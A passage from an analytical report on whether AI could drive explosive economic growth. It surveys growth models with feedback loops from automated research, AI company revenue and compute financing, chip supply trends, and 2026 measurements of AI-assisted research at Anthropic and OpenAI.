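Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates AI development and the wider economy together. More compute and better algorithms let AI do more of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest to make households as well off as possible over their lifetimes. The planner spends more than 10 percent of world GDP on compute, about 50 times the level of early 2025. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much, because automating the economy sooner is so valuable. While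 automation proceeds, the world economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its historical average of about 3 percent a year. Epoch AI warns against taking the numbers literally, since the model lets AI replace people without robots and its default settings put 20 percent of world output into AI immediately. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* still reports that explosive growth might occur in more scenarios than the modellers had expected. However, the planner invests in advance because it foresees the benefits, and real investors may not invest so early.

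### Automating production or research alone

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) examined the two kinds of automation separately. Today an extra machine usually needs someone to run it, so adding machines without adding workers soon brings little extra output. That limit would disappear if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Suppose 100 robots supply everything people consume and also build 30 new robots a year. The next year, the 130 robots build 39 more, and output grows 30 percent a year without any new inventions. If engineers also keep improving the robots, the growth rate itself rises.

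Scarce natural resources would prevent the growth rate from rising forever, but the rate could still become very high. In Trammell and Korinek's model, technological progress of 1 percent a year supports output growth of about 1.5 percent when capital earns a third of all income. If machines earned 95 percent and natural resources the other 5 percent, the same progress would support growth of 20 percent.

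Automating research alone has a weaker effect, because production still needs people and ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek use the economy-wide r of about one third, so doubling research effort eventually improves technology by 26 percent. The richer economy can then afford 26 percent more research machines, which improve technology by another 8 percent, and the next round adds less than 3 percent.

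The temporary speed-up could still be large. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. Faster research would also lead sooner to machines that can take over production, so a boom that began in research might never fade.

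An r of one third may also be the wrong figure for automated research. Trammell and Korinek point out that r is much higher for chips and AI software, high enough that growth could be explosive even if production always needed people. The effect of automating research therefore depends heavily on which research AI automates. Trammell and Korinek also note that growth could be slower because some experiments have to wait for others and companies may not pay for inventions that a rival will soon make obsolete.

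### A condition that adds up the loops

Davidson and colleagues, who include Korinek, separate the sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They call growth explosive when the growth rate itself keeps rising, and in their model this happens if:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy. The subscripts stand for the production of goods and services (Y), research on AI software (S), research on computer hardware (H) and research on all other technology (A). Each β measures how quickly discoveries get harder to find in one kind of research. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, 1/β equals r. Capital's share of income is α, so labour's share is 1−α.

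The terms are added because each measures one way that a 1 percent rise in AI labour leads to more AI labour. The extra labour eventually makes software f_S/β_S percent and hardware f_H/β_H percent more efficient, and both gains let the economy run more AI workers. In ordinary production, the extra labour raises output by f_Y percent once companies have bought the buildings and machines to go with it. Better technology elsewhere raises output by another f_A/((1−α)β_A) percent. If spending on chips rises in step with output, these increases in output also lead to more AI workers. When the four effects total more than 1 percent, each round increases AI labour by a larger percentage than the one before.

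With a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other technology, and a labour share of 0.6, the condition gives these totals:

| Tasks that AI does | Output | Software | Hardware | Other technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All production of goods and services | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
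| All research on other technology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 13.3% of every sector | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| All software research and 5% of every other sector | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

Full automation of software research reaches exactly the threshold for explosive growth, and so does full automation of ordinary production. At the threshold, growth is steady, like that of the robots that build 30 percent more of themselves each year, though a steady rate can be very fast. Automating slightly more than a fifth of hardware research, or slightly more than 13 percent of every sector, is enough to cross the threshold.

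In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues combined full automation of software research with 5 percent automation everywhere else. Output became infinite within six years, which economists call a singularity. In reality, some physical limit would prevent this. The total for this case is 0.33 above the threshold, and 0.25 of the 0.33 comes from hardware research. Most of the excess therefore comes from AI doing 5 percent of the research on chips, and AI's contribution to ordinary production adds very little.

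The totals are only as reliable as the values of β. Suppose the need for experiments halves the returns to software research, a possibility Eth and Davidson allowed for. The software term is then at most 0.5, and AI must also do about 8 percent of everything else to reach the threshold. If we also lower r for hardware research from 5 to 1, the figure rises to about 20 percent. Under these pessimistic assumptions, acceleration would require more automation outside AI research, but still much less than most of the economy.

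Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) used an early form of this mathematics to assess each loop separately. It assumes that AI has fully automated the relevant work and that nobody deliberately slows it down. Under these assumptions, it gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration on its own, compared with 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production. The software estimate reflects an r of around 1.

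For chip design, Forethought starts from a historical r of about 5. It lowers this to 3 because labour is perhaps 60 percent of what chip research needs, doubles it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, and then lowers it to around 4 because easy discoveries are running out. Some experts think current chip designs are close to physical limits, which is a reason to lower the estimate further. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots pushes r above 1 unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

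Combining the software and chip design loops raises the odds that progress would accelerate to 75 percent, and adding chip production raises them to 90 percent. These odds are rough judgements and don't cover how fast progress would go. Of the three loops taken individually, chip production has the highest odds, but each round of it involves building factories.

### When the economy is a single company

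The output term in this condition describes a whole country or the world. Cunningham and colleagues present a loop diagram and a similar condition, both of which apply to a single AI company as well as a country. The software part of their condition measures how much software improvements speed up further improvements by making AI more capable. The economic part starts from the revenue that more capable AI earns. Some of this revenue pays for training compute and data, which improve the next model directly. The rest pays for experiments and inference compute, which speed up research.

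The strength of the economic part depends on how much revenue responds to capability. Suppose the software part is 0.6, and the economic part is 1.1 times the percentage by which revenue rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable. If a country's output rises by only 0.1 percent, the total is 0.71 and progress doesn't accelerate on its own. If an AI company's revenue rises by 0.5 percent, the total is 1.15 and progress accelerates. These numbers are invented, but the contrast is realistic because AI can greatly increase the revenue of the company that sells it long before it has a similar effect on a country's output.

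Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute and data grow in proportion to revenue. This is easiest for a company that buys too few chips to drive up their price. It becomes harder when all the leading companies expand together, and the limits of the chip industry then matter more. They also expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and they exclude the economic loops from their calculation that today's feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

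Part of the economic loop needs no progress in software. More capable AI earns more, the earnings pay for a larger training run, and the larger run produces more capable AI. If this feedback were strong enough, it would accelerate AI progress by itself. That would be the purest form of the mechanism behind the broad-automation view, provided that the earnings came from work throughout the economy.

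### Software that accelerates while output does not

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve AI software, from broad capability, which raises economic output. An AI system that is excellent at making training programs run faster, for example, may be no better at managing a building site. The paper's condition for software progress to accelerate includes only narrow capability, so if the feedback between narrow capability and software progress is strong enough, that progress can accelerate even if broad capability hardly changes.

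Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on how much of each software gain carries over to ordinary work, and on whether that proportion shrinks. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1, and each 1 percent gain in software efficiency reduces the next gain's effect on broad capability by 0.3 percent. The corresponding strength for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold, so software progress speeds up while progress in broad capability slows down. A shortage of data on ordinary work could cause this, because better algorithms would keep helping with tasks that a computer can check but would help less and less with other tasks.

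The model separates the two kinds of capability much too sharply, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Tasks that are easy to check include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, so even a narrow acceleration would affect parts of the economy. Skills learned on such tasks may also transfer to other tasks. Still, the model describes a coherent position between the two main views, in which AI research accelerates first and the rest of the economy doesn't follow for some time.

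The same problem can arise within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes a thousand times as efficient, the total compute falls by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve uses nearly all the compute. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Growth spurts are most likely where results take few resources to verify, as when AI makes finished models run faster. New model designs take more resources to test, so AI may take longer to speed up that work.

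### Weak links

Charles Jones, who attributes half of American growth to new ideas in his growth accounts, applied this kind of reasoning to the whole economy with Christopher Tonetti. In their January 2026 paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they calculated that accelerating automation would raise output per person only 4 percent above its previous trend by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. Growth in their model accelerates for at least 75 years, but very slowly.

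They attribute the slowness to "weak links", tasks that the economy can't do without and can't easily replace with others. In the January version, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would make the country only 2 percent richer. Infinitely productive machines for half of all paid work, which Jones and Tonetti use as a stand-in for every job done at a computer, would raise output by 50 percent. The same machines would more than triple output if σ were 0.75, and raise it without limit if σ were 1. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. This is close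 to Erdil and Barnett's broad-automation view, though they are writing about AI progress and Jones is writing about income.

Davidson and colleagues' condition corresponds to a σ of 1, which helps explain why automating 5 percent of tasks can have such a large effect. If AI does 5 percent of the tasks in hardware research and the amount of AI labour grows a millionfold, the research input doubles. With a σ of 0.5, it grows by only about 5 percent, however much AI labour is added. In that case, if the automated share stayed at 5 percent, the contributions from outside software research would fade and the total would fall from 1.33 to 1.

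But Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automated share of tasks rises fast enough. In the task model that Trammell and Korinek describe, if machines are plentiful and σ is 0.5, output quadruples each time the share of tasks that need people halves, because the same workers can concentrate on half as many tasks and fewer weak links remain. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. At that pace, the human share halves about every 40 years. If AI halved it every two years, the remaining weak links would no longer keep growth slow.

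*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement mainly to weak links, but the speed of automation seems to matter at least as much. Jones and Tonetti calculate the total strength of the feedback in their model at 1.40, where anything above 1 eventually leads to an explosion. This is slightly more than the 1.33 in the six-year simulation, although the two measures aren't identical. Their rule of thumb for the time until output becomes infinite is 1 / ((1.40 − 1) × the initial growth rate). That gives 178 years if the economy starts out growing 1.4 percent a year, and five years if the initial rate is 50 percent. AI software and the stock of AI chips have both been growing faster than 50 percent a year.

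In March 2026, Jones and Tonetti revised their model, lowering σ to 0.3, which makes weak links more restrictive, and ran two scenarios. In the first, automation continues as it has in American business generally, where machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Output is 13 percent above trend in 2060. In the second, the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, where the gap has been 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Faster improvement in machines thus turned a small acceleration into explosive growth, despite the more restrictive weak links.

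*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of the model, also focuses on timing. It puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040. The critic expects at least 30 percent, because automation may come earlier than Jones allows for.

The historical pace of automation is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated them in each period, a step they call "heroic". If automation has been only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their broader historical finding is more convincing. They calculate that 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 while existing kinds of machines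 kept improving.

Jones and Tonetti treat research as something the economy buys with its ordinary output, so automating goods and automating ideas are a single process. This is the most important assumption for the dispute about AI research, because it means that AI in the model can't take over software research while people still do most other work. The model also has only one kind of research, with an r of one third, far below the estimates for AI software.

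This model can represent AI that races ahead in research only as an increase in research productivity imposed from outside. When Jones and Tonetti added a one-time 25 percent increase to the January version, output in 2040 was 22 percent above trend instead of 4 percent. They chose 25 percent for illustration. A software explosion might raise research productivity far more or, if its gains stayed narrow, hardly at all outside computing. A forecast of slow GDP growth is therefore compatible with very fast progress in AI software, at least until the software is good enough to remove the weak links.

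## Revenue, investment and the supply of computing power

In the growth models, part of any extra output automatically becomes new chips, but in the AI industry the money passes through several companies first. For example, a software firm pays Anthropic for the text that Anthropic's model, Claude, reads and writes for the firm's programmers. Anthropic spends much of that money renting chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which build more data centres and buy or design more chips to fill them. Those chips run Claude and train its successor, and if the successor is better, programmers use it for more of their work.

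Investors who expect AI to earn a great deal later will pay for chips now, so the loop can run for years on expected revenue. It is less secure during those years, because investors can change their minds much faster than customers change how they work.

### Who pays for the chips

Anthropic's revenue comes fairly close to covering its costs. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.95 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of this, or almost 60%, on computing, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. After its other costs, it made an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

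OpenAI depends more on investors. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). But OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*), and it also has to pay its staff.

Both companies are counting on growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments by Anthropic, nearly all for computing. About half, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds Anthropic's current run-rate revenue of $81 billion.

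The companies that own most of the data centres spend even more. By July 2026, analysts expected AI capital spending of about $730 billion for the year, up from a forecast of $485 billion in January, according to The Next Web (2026). You and Bye cite an estimate that all generative AI products together were earning about $175 billion a year in June, or roughly a quarter of that. (The comparison is rough, because some of the new capacity serves advertising and other uses.)

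Profits from older businesses such as search, advertising and online shopping have filled most of the gap, but they are growing too slowly to keep doing so. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70 percent a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown only about 23 percent a year. On these trends, their combined spending would overtake their operating cash around the third quarter of 2026 and exceed it by 38 percent a year later. Oracle's spending already exceeds its operating cash, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028. All five companies remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its lifetime.

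The five companies are therefore turning to outside investors. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows how much investors will lend against expected revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed $34.5 billion in loans for Google-designed chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, guarantees most of the repayments on $30 billion of the debt. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75 percent interest, and the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres,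 and Google covers part of the risk that the tenant stops paying rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The case shows that lenders will finance an AI company far beyond its current revenue. It is weaker evidence about a general slump, because the guarantors sell to the same industry, so their earnings would fall just when lenders called on them.

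Revenue alone is therefore too narrow a measure of the loop within a single company. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies get more of their budgets from investors, based on those investors' expectations, than from current sales. So the strength of the loop depends on how much extra money a better model attracts from customers and investors together, which nobody has measured.

### Erdil's extrapolation from Nvidia's sales

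In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil used the trend in Nvidia's revenue to estimate how long the revenue loop would take to reach most ordinary work. He chose Nvidia because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to AI companies, cloud companies and many others.

Erdil estimated the revenue that would correspond to automating all remote work. In the United States, wages make up about 60 percent of GDP, and jobs that can be done from home account for 46 percent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The American economy is about a quarter of the world's, so he multiplied by four to get $30 trillion, then lowered this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere suit remote work.

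If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, which Erdil thought was too fast. Since early 2023, revenue had instead grown in a straight line, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to the annual rate. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries, which he thought was too slow. He preferred a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. This supported his median estimate of about 20 years.

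Erdil cited the internet as a precedent for a slowdown. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, growing from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

So far, Nvidia has grown faster than Erdil expected. Its quarterly revenue rose 103 percent, from $57.0 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025 to $115.8 billion a year later. Straight-line growth at the old pace would have brought it to $77 billion. Growth also sped up. Sales to data centres rose 110 percent over that year, whereas Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had estimated that Nvidia's AI sales grew about 70 percent a year after the 2023 surge. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

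The latest quarter amounts to $463 billion a year. From there, the time to $20 trillion depends on which path one assumes:

| Path of Nvidia's revenue from October 2026 | Years to reach $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 5.4 |
| Next doubling takes one year, each later one 43 percent longer than the last | 14 |
| Straight line at the past year's pace | 83 |
| Straight line at the pace Erdil observed in 2025 | 244 |

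The first path ends in early 2032, at the early end of the range from Erdil's simple extrapolation. The second uses his slowdown of 30 percent per doubling and ends around 2040, a few years before his median date. The data so far are therefore evidence against an early slowdown. But they cover only a year and a half, and internet companies had a decade of doubling before their growth slowed.

A more basic problem is that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend in the hope of automating work, not how much work AI does, so a bubble would raise it without any automation. Automation could also come at a much lower revenue, because the $20 trillion threshold assumes that the world will pay about as much for AI labour as it now pays people. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of today's wages, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and Nvidia would reach it in about two years at its current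 pace. Erdil's case for a long wait therefore depends heavily on how much AI labour will cost.

Sales of AI itself are a more direct measure than sales of chips, and they have grown faster. You and Bye calculate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach $20 trillion in less than five years. You and Bye also calculate that it would match the size of the whole world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive, but use it to show that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy.

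They offer two explanations for the 2026 surge. It may be a one-time jump that began when coding agents became widely useful in late 2025, much as revenue jumped after ChatGPT appeared and then grew more slowly. Or each new level of ability may open another large market. Anthropic's more recent figures fit a slowdown better. Its run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 but rose only about 25 percent from the end of July to the end of October, from $65 billion to $81 billion. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Even so, growth of 25 percent a quarter is a 2.4-fold increase a year.

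The surge also weakens one argument for the broad-automation view. Much of the new revenue came from coding tools, while AI's total revenue was still less than 0.2 percent of world output. So the revenue loop can grow very fast on a narrow range of work. It may not be able to keep growing that fast without spreading to other work, because demand for software is also limited.

### What a chip earns

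Erdil supported his doubts about cheap AI labour by dividing the AI industry's revenue by its computing power. In early 2025, the world's AI data centres had computing power equal to a few million H100s, the Nvidia chip that led the market in 2023. The industry earned a few tens of billions of dollars a year, or about $10,000 per H100-equivalent, which is close to the world's average output per person. Revenue per H100-equivalent had stayed flat since ChatGPT appeared, although AI had become far more capable. Erdil saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise before AI automated the economy, and thought it might fall by 2030.

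His figure was still accurate at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI then had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had more than a million. Their combined revenue was $30 billion, or about $11,000 per H100-equivalent.

Revenue per chip has probably risen since. If the two companies' computing power grew at a rate of fourfold a year, as Epoch AI expected in May 2026, they had between six and seven million H100-equivalents by August, and their $105 billion in revenue comes to about $16,000 per chip. The figure for the whole industry is lower. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that around 25 million H100-equivalents were working in mid-2026, which would put revenue at about $7,000 per chip, but many of those chips are used to select advertisements or videos rather than to run AI services that are sold directly.

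It is unclear how well any of these figures measures the usefulness of AI. When several companies sell similar models, competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running them. A chip could do the work of ten people and still earn little more than its rent. An H100 commonly rents for $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people said how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. Their answers implied that users gain substantially more from chatbots than AI companies earn. A figure could therefore stay flat while AI became much more productive. The recent rise is equally ambiguous, because chips were scarce in 2026 and rental prices went up by about 30 percent.

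Erdil's figure is more useful for analyzing the revenue loop than for measuring productivity. If revenue per chip stays near the cost of a chip, an AI company can't pay for rapid growth from sales alone, so investors have to pay for the rest.

### How much compute AI workers would need

Erdil also tried to estimate when there would be enough chips to run AI workers across the economy. He assumed that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, roughly what one H100 does. Eight billion brains would therefore do about 8 × 10^24 operations per second.

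If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations in 20 years. With $10 trillion a year to spend, the calculation is:

3 × 10^20 operations per dollar × 10^13 dollars a year ÷ 3.15 × 10^7 seconds a year ≈ 10^26 operations per second

That is a little over ten times the total for all human brains. Erdil treated this as a reasonable default for when AI work would overtake human work in economic importance, because he didn't know whether AI would use computation better or worse than the brain.

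By this measure, the chips sold by the end of 2025 equalled about 20 million brains. If that number grew 2.6-fold every year, it would pass eight billion in 2032, much earlier than Erdil's calculation suggests. Sustaining that growth would require spending to double every year, because chips become only about 30 percent more cost-effective annually. Spending would rise from about $730 billion in 2026 to more than $20 trillion in 2031. Erdil's reasoning about hardware is therefore sound, and the weak point in his estimate is the assumption that each AI worker needs as much computing power as a brain.

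He expected AI workers to need at least that much at first, because AI learns less from each example than people do and because its advantage in cost and speed shrinks on tasks that people are good at. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that skills people find effortless, such as seeing and moving, are often the hardest for machines, probably because evolution has refined them for so long. Erdil applied the same idea to office work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he wrote, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. He expected the advantage to shrink further on long tasks that combine text, images and action.

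The pattern he describes holds when AI first masters a task, but the cost then falls. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At that pace, an AI worker that costs a hundred times as much as a person would match the person's cost in less than two years. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the decline, so most of it must come from software and smaller models.

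This reply is also limited, because the five tests have clear answers and nobody has shown that costs fall as fast for a month-long project with colleagues and changing goals. Each new generation of agents also tends to use more computation per task, so the newest abilities can remain expensive even as older ones become almost free.

Estimates of how many AI agents could run at once suggest that Erdil's assumption was reasonable for the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models. If the stock of chips reaches about 135 million H100-equivalents by then, each agent would use roughly one to four H100-equivalents. However, efficient open models would allow billions of agents, and agents can work through the night. The capacity to run agents is also growing faster than computing power.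 It rose 4.6-fold in one year, as Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, while computing power rose 2.6-fold.

The worldwide total matters much less for the AI-research-first view. Even if each AI researcher needed a whole H100, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run 1.7 million of them, far more people than OpenAI employs. A laboratory needs only a small part of its own chips to replace its researchers, whereas replacing the world's office workers takes a large part of all the chips in the world. Erdil's brain estimate therefore adds little to his main objection to a software explosion, which is the shortage of compute for experiments.

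### How fast the supply of chips can grow

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

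The revenue of the leading AI companies grew much faster in 2026 than in 2025, but the supply of chips did not. Much of the extra money went into higher prices instead. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, partly because some of that spending pays for power contracts and buildings that will be useful only later. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) likewise found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. At least for now, spending on chips is growing faster than the chip industry can expand.

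A single company can increase its compute faster than the industry does by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies together start with a fifth of all compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five.

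After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. To keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. That spending will be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1 percent of world output, and three doublings would take it to $8 trillion. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI has started to accelerate the whole economy.

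This is the best financial evidence for the broad-automation view. Compute can't keep growing at its recent pace for another decade unless AI earns money from a much larger part of the economy. But this doesn't show that software progress must slow if compute growth does, and Epoch AI expects no sudden halt, since companies can still do research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

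### If investors lose confidence

The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that investors were growing nervous about the huge sums going into AI, just as Anthropic prepared to raise around $100 billion in its initial public offering. A fall in share prices would make expansion more expensive. If a company's shares lose a quarter of their value, it has to issue a third more shares to raise the same amount. Lenders may also ask for higher interest or stronger guarantees. But existing contracts delay the effect. For example, the lenders financing Anthropic's chips expect to pay out the loans in about 16 stages over a little more than a year.

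Chips already bought would remain through a long slump, and new purchases would add to them. Suppose chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year and spending then stops rising. Because chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the total stock of compute would still grow by about 80 percent in the first year and 57 percent in the second. If spending halved instead, the stock would grow by about 40 percent in the first year. These growth rates are slow by recent standards.

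Local politics could limit growth even when money is available, because residents who oppose a data centre can press officials to refuse a permit. The company can build elsewhere, but it can't easily replace a site that already has permits and a large power connection. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic spread its building programme across several developers partly to get more of these scarce sites at once. Local opposition could therefore delay construction and raise costs even if companies eventually found other sites.

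### Whether automated research needs the revenue loop

A software explosion needs no new chips in principle, but someone has to pay for the existing ones until AI can do the research. Automated researchers also already use a growing amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so growth will soon have to slow, or the agents will need chips now used for customers and experiments.

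Revenue pays for chips, but every chip that serves a customer is unavailable for research. A company that believed it was close to an intelligence explosion could turn customers away and use the freed chips for its own AI researchers, as long as investors or its savings covered the bills. In the faster scenarios that Davidson and Houlden simulate, it would have to do this for perhaps a year.

A slump would therefore affect the two routes to faster progress differently. Broad automation needs money for many years, first to build the chips for AI workers across the economy and then to enlarge the chip industry. Automated AI research needs money only until the software loop can run on the chips already in place. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so after a crash its owner would rather rent it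 out cheaply than leave it idle. A laboratory that still had cash could then rent more compute for its researchers than before.

But most leading laboratories don't have that much cash. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute on long contracts, so if a crash came before AI could do the research, they might be unable to pay. The chips would then go to richer companies such as Google, or to customers with no interest in AI research. The software loop could still start later, at whichever company had kept its chips and its researchers.

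## Measurements of AI research inside the leading companies

A laboratory needs outside money until AI can do the research, and the companies' own records are the best evidence of how close that is. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of newly added code as of May 2026, and by August it led about 26 percent of research and development work. In the spring, staff reported that AI made them roughly four times as productive. By October, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before late 2025. These figures are compatible because they measure different things, and only the last measures the pace of AI progress.

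### Code and agent hours

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) dates the change to February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Before then, Claude's share of new code was in the low single digits. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues report that it was about eight times as high by the second quarter of 2026.

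The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up the work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value. For example, an engineer might still write 100 important lines a day by hand while an agent adds 900 lines of charts and one-off checks that nobody would have bothered with before. AI would then be writing 90 percent of the code without speeding up the important work.

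In July 2026, METR calculated that the eightfold increase in code would make researchers 2.75 to 2.91 times as productive if the new code were as useful as the old. The gain is far below eightfold because research needs much besides code. A simple formula that weights code and everything else equally gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the range falls to 2.33 to 2.66. Even that may be too high. METR notes that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and that some of the extra code may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code.

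OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use agents. The share of its research compute that runs coding models rose 100-fold, but it must have started at 1 percent or less, since a share can't exceed 100 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that are easier to interpret. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a person. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked fewer total hours than the staff. These figures measure effort, and an hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's.

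### Work that AI leads

A company needs a list of research tasks before it can measure how much of its research AI does without close supervision. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides one, because the government's task list for computer scientists is too vague to be useful. The paper lists more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training, analysing results and communicating them. One task might be to watch a training run and restore it when something goes wrong. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

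Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that a list of what people do now may describe automated research poorly. For instance, automated researchers might never need to write a memo summarising their results, and they might make progress in ways that no human team does.

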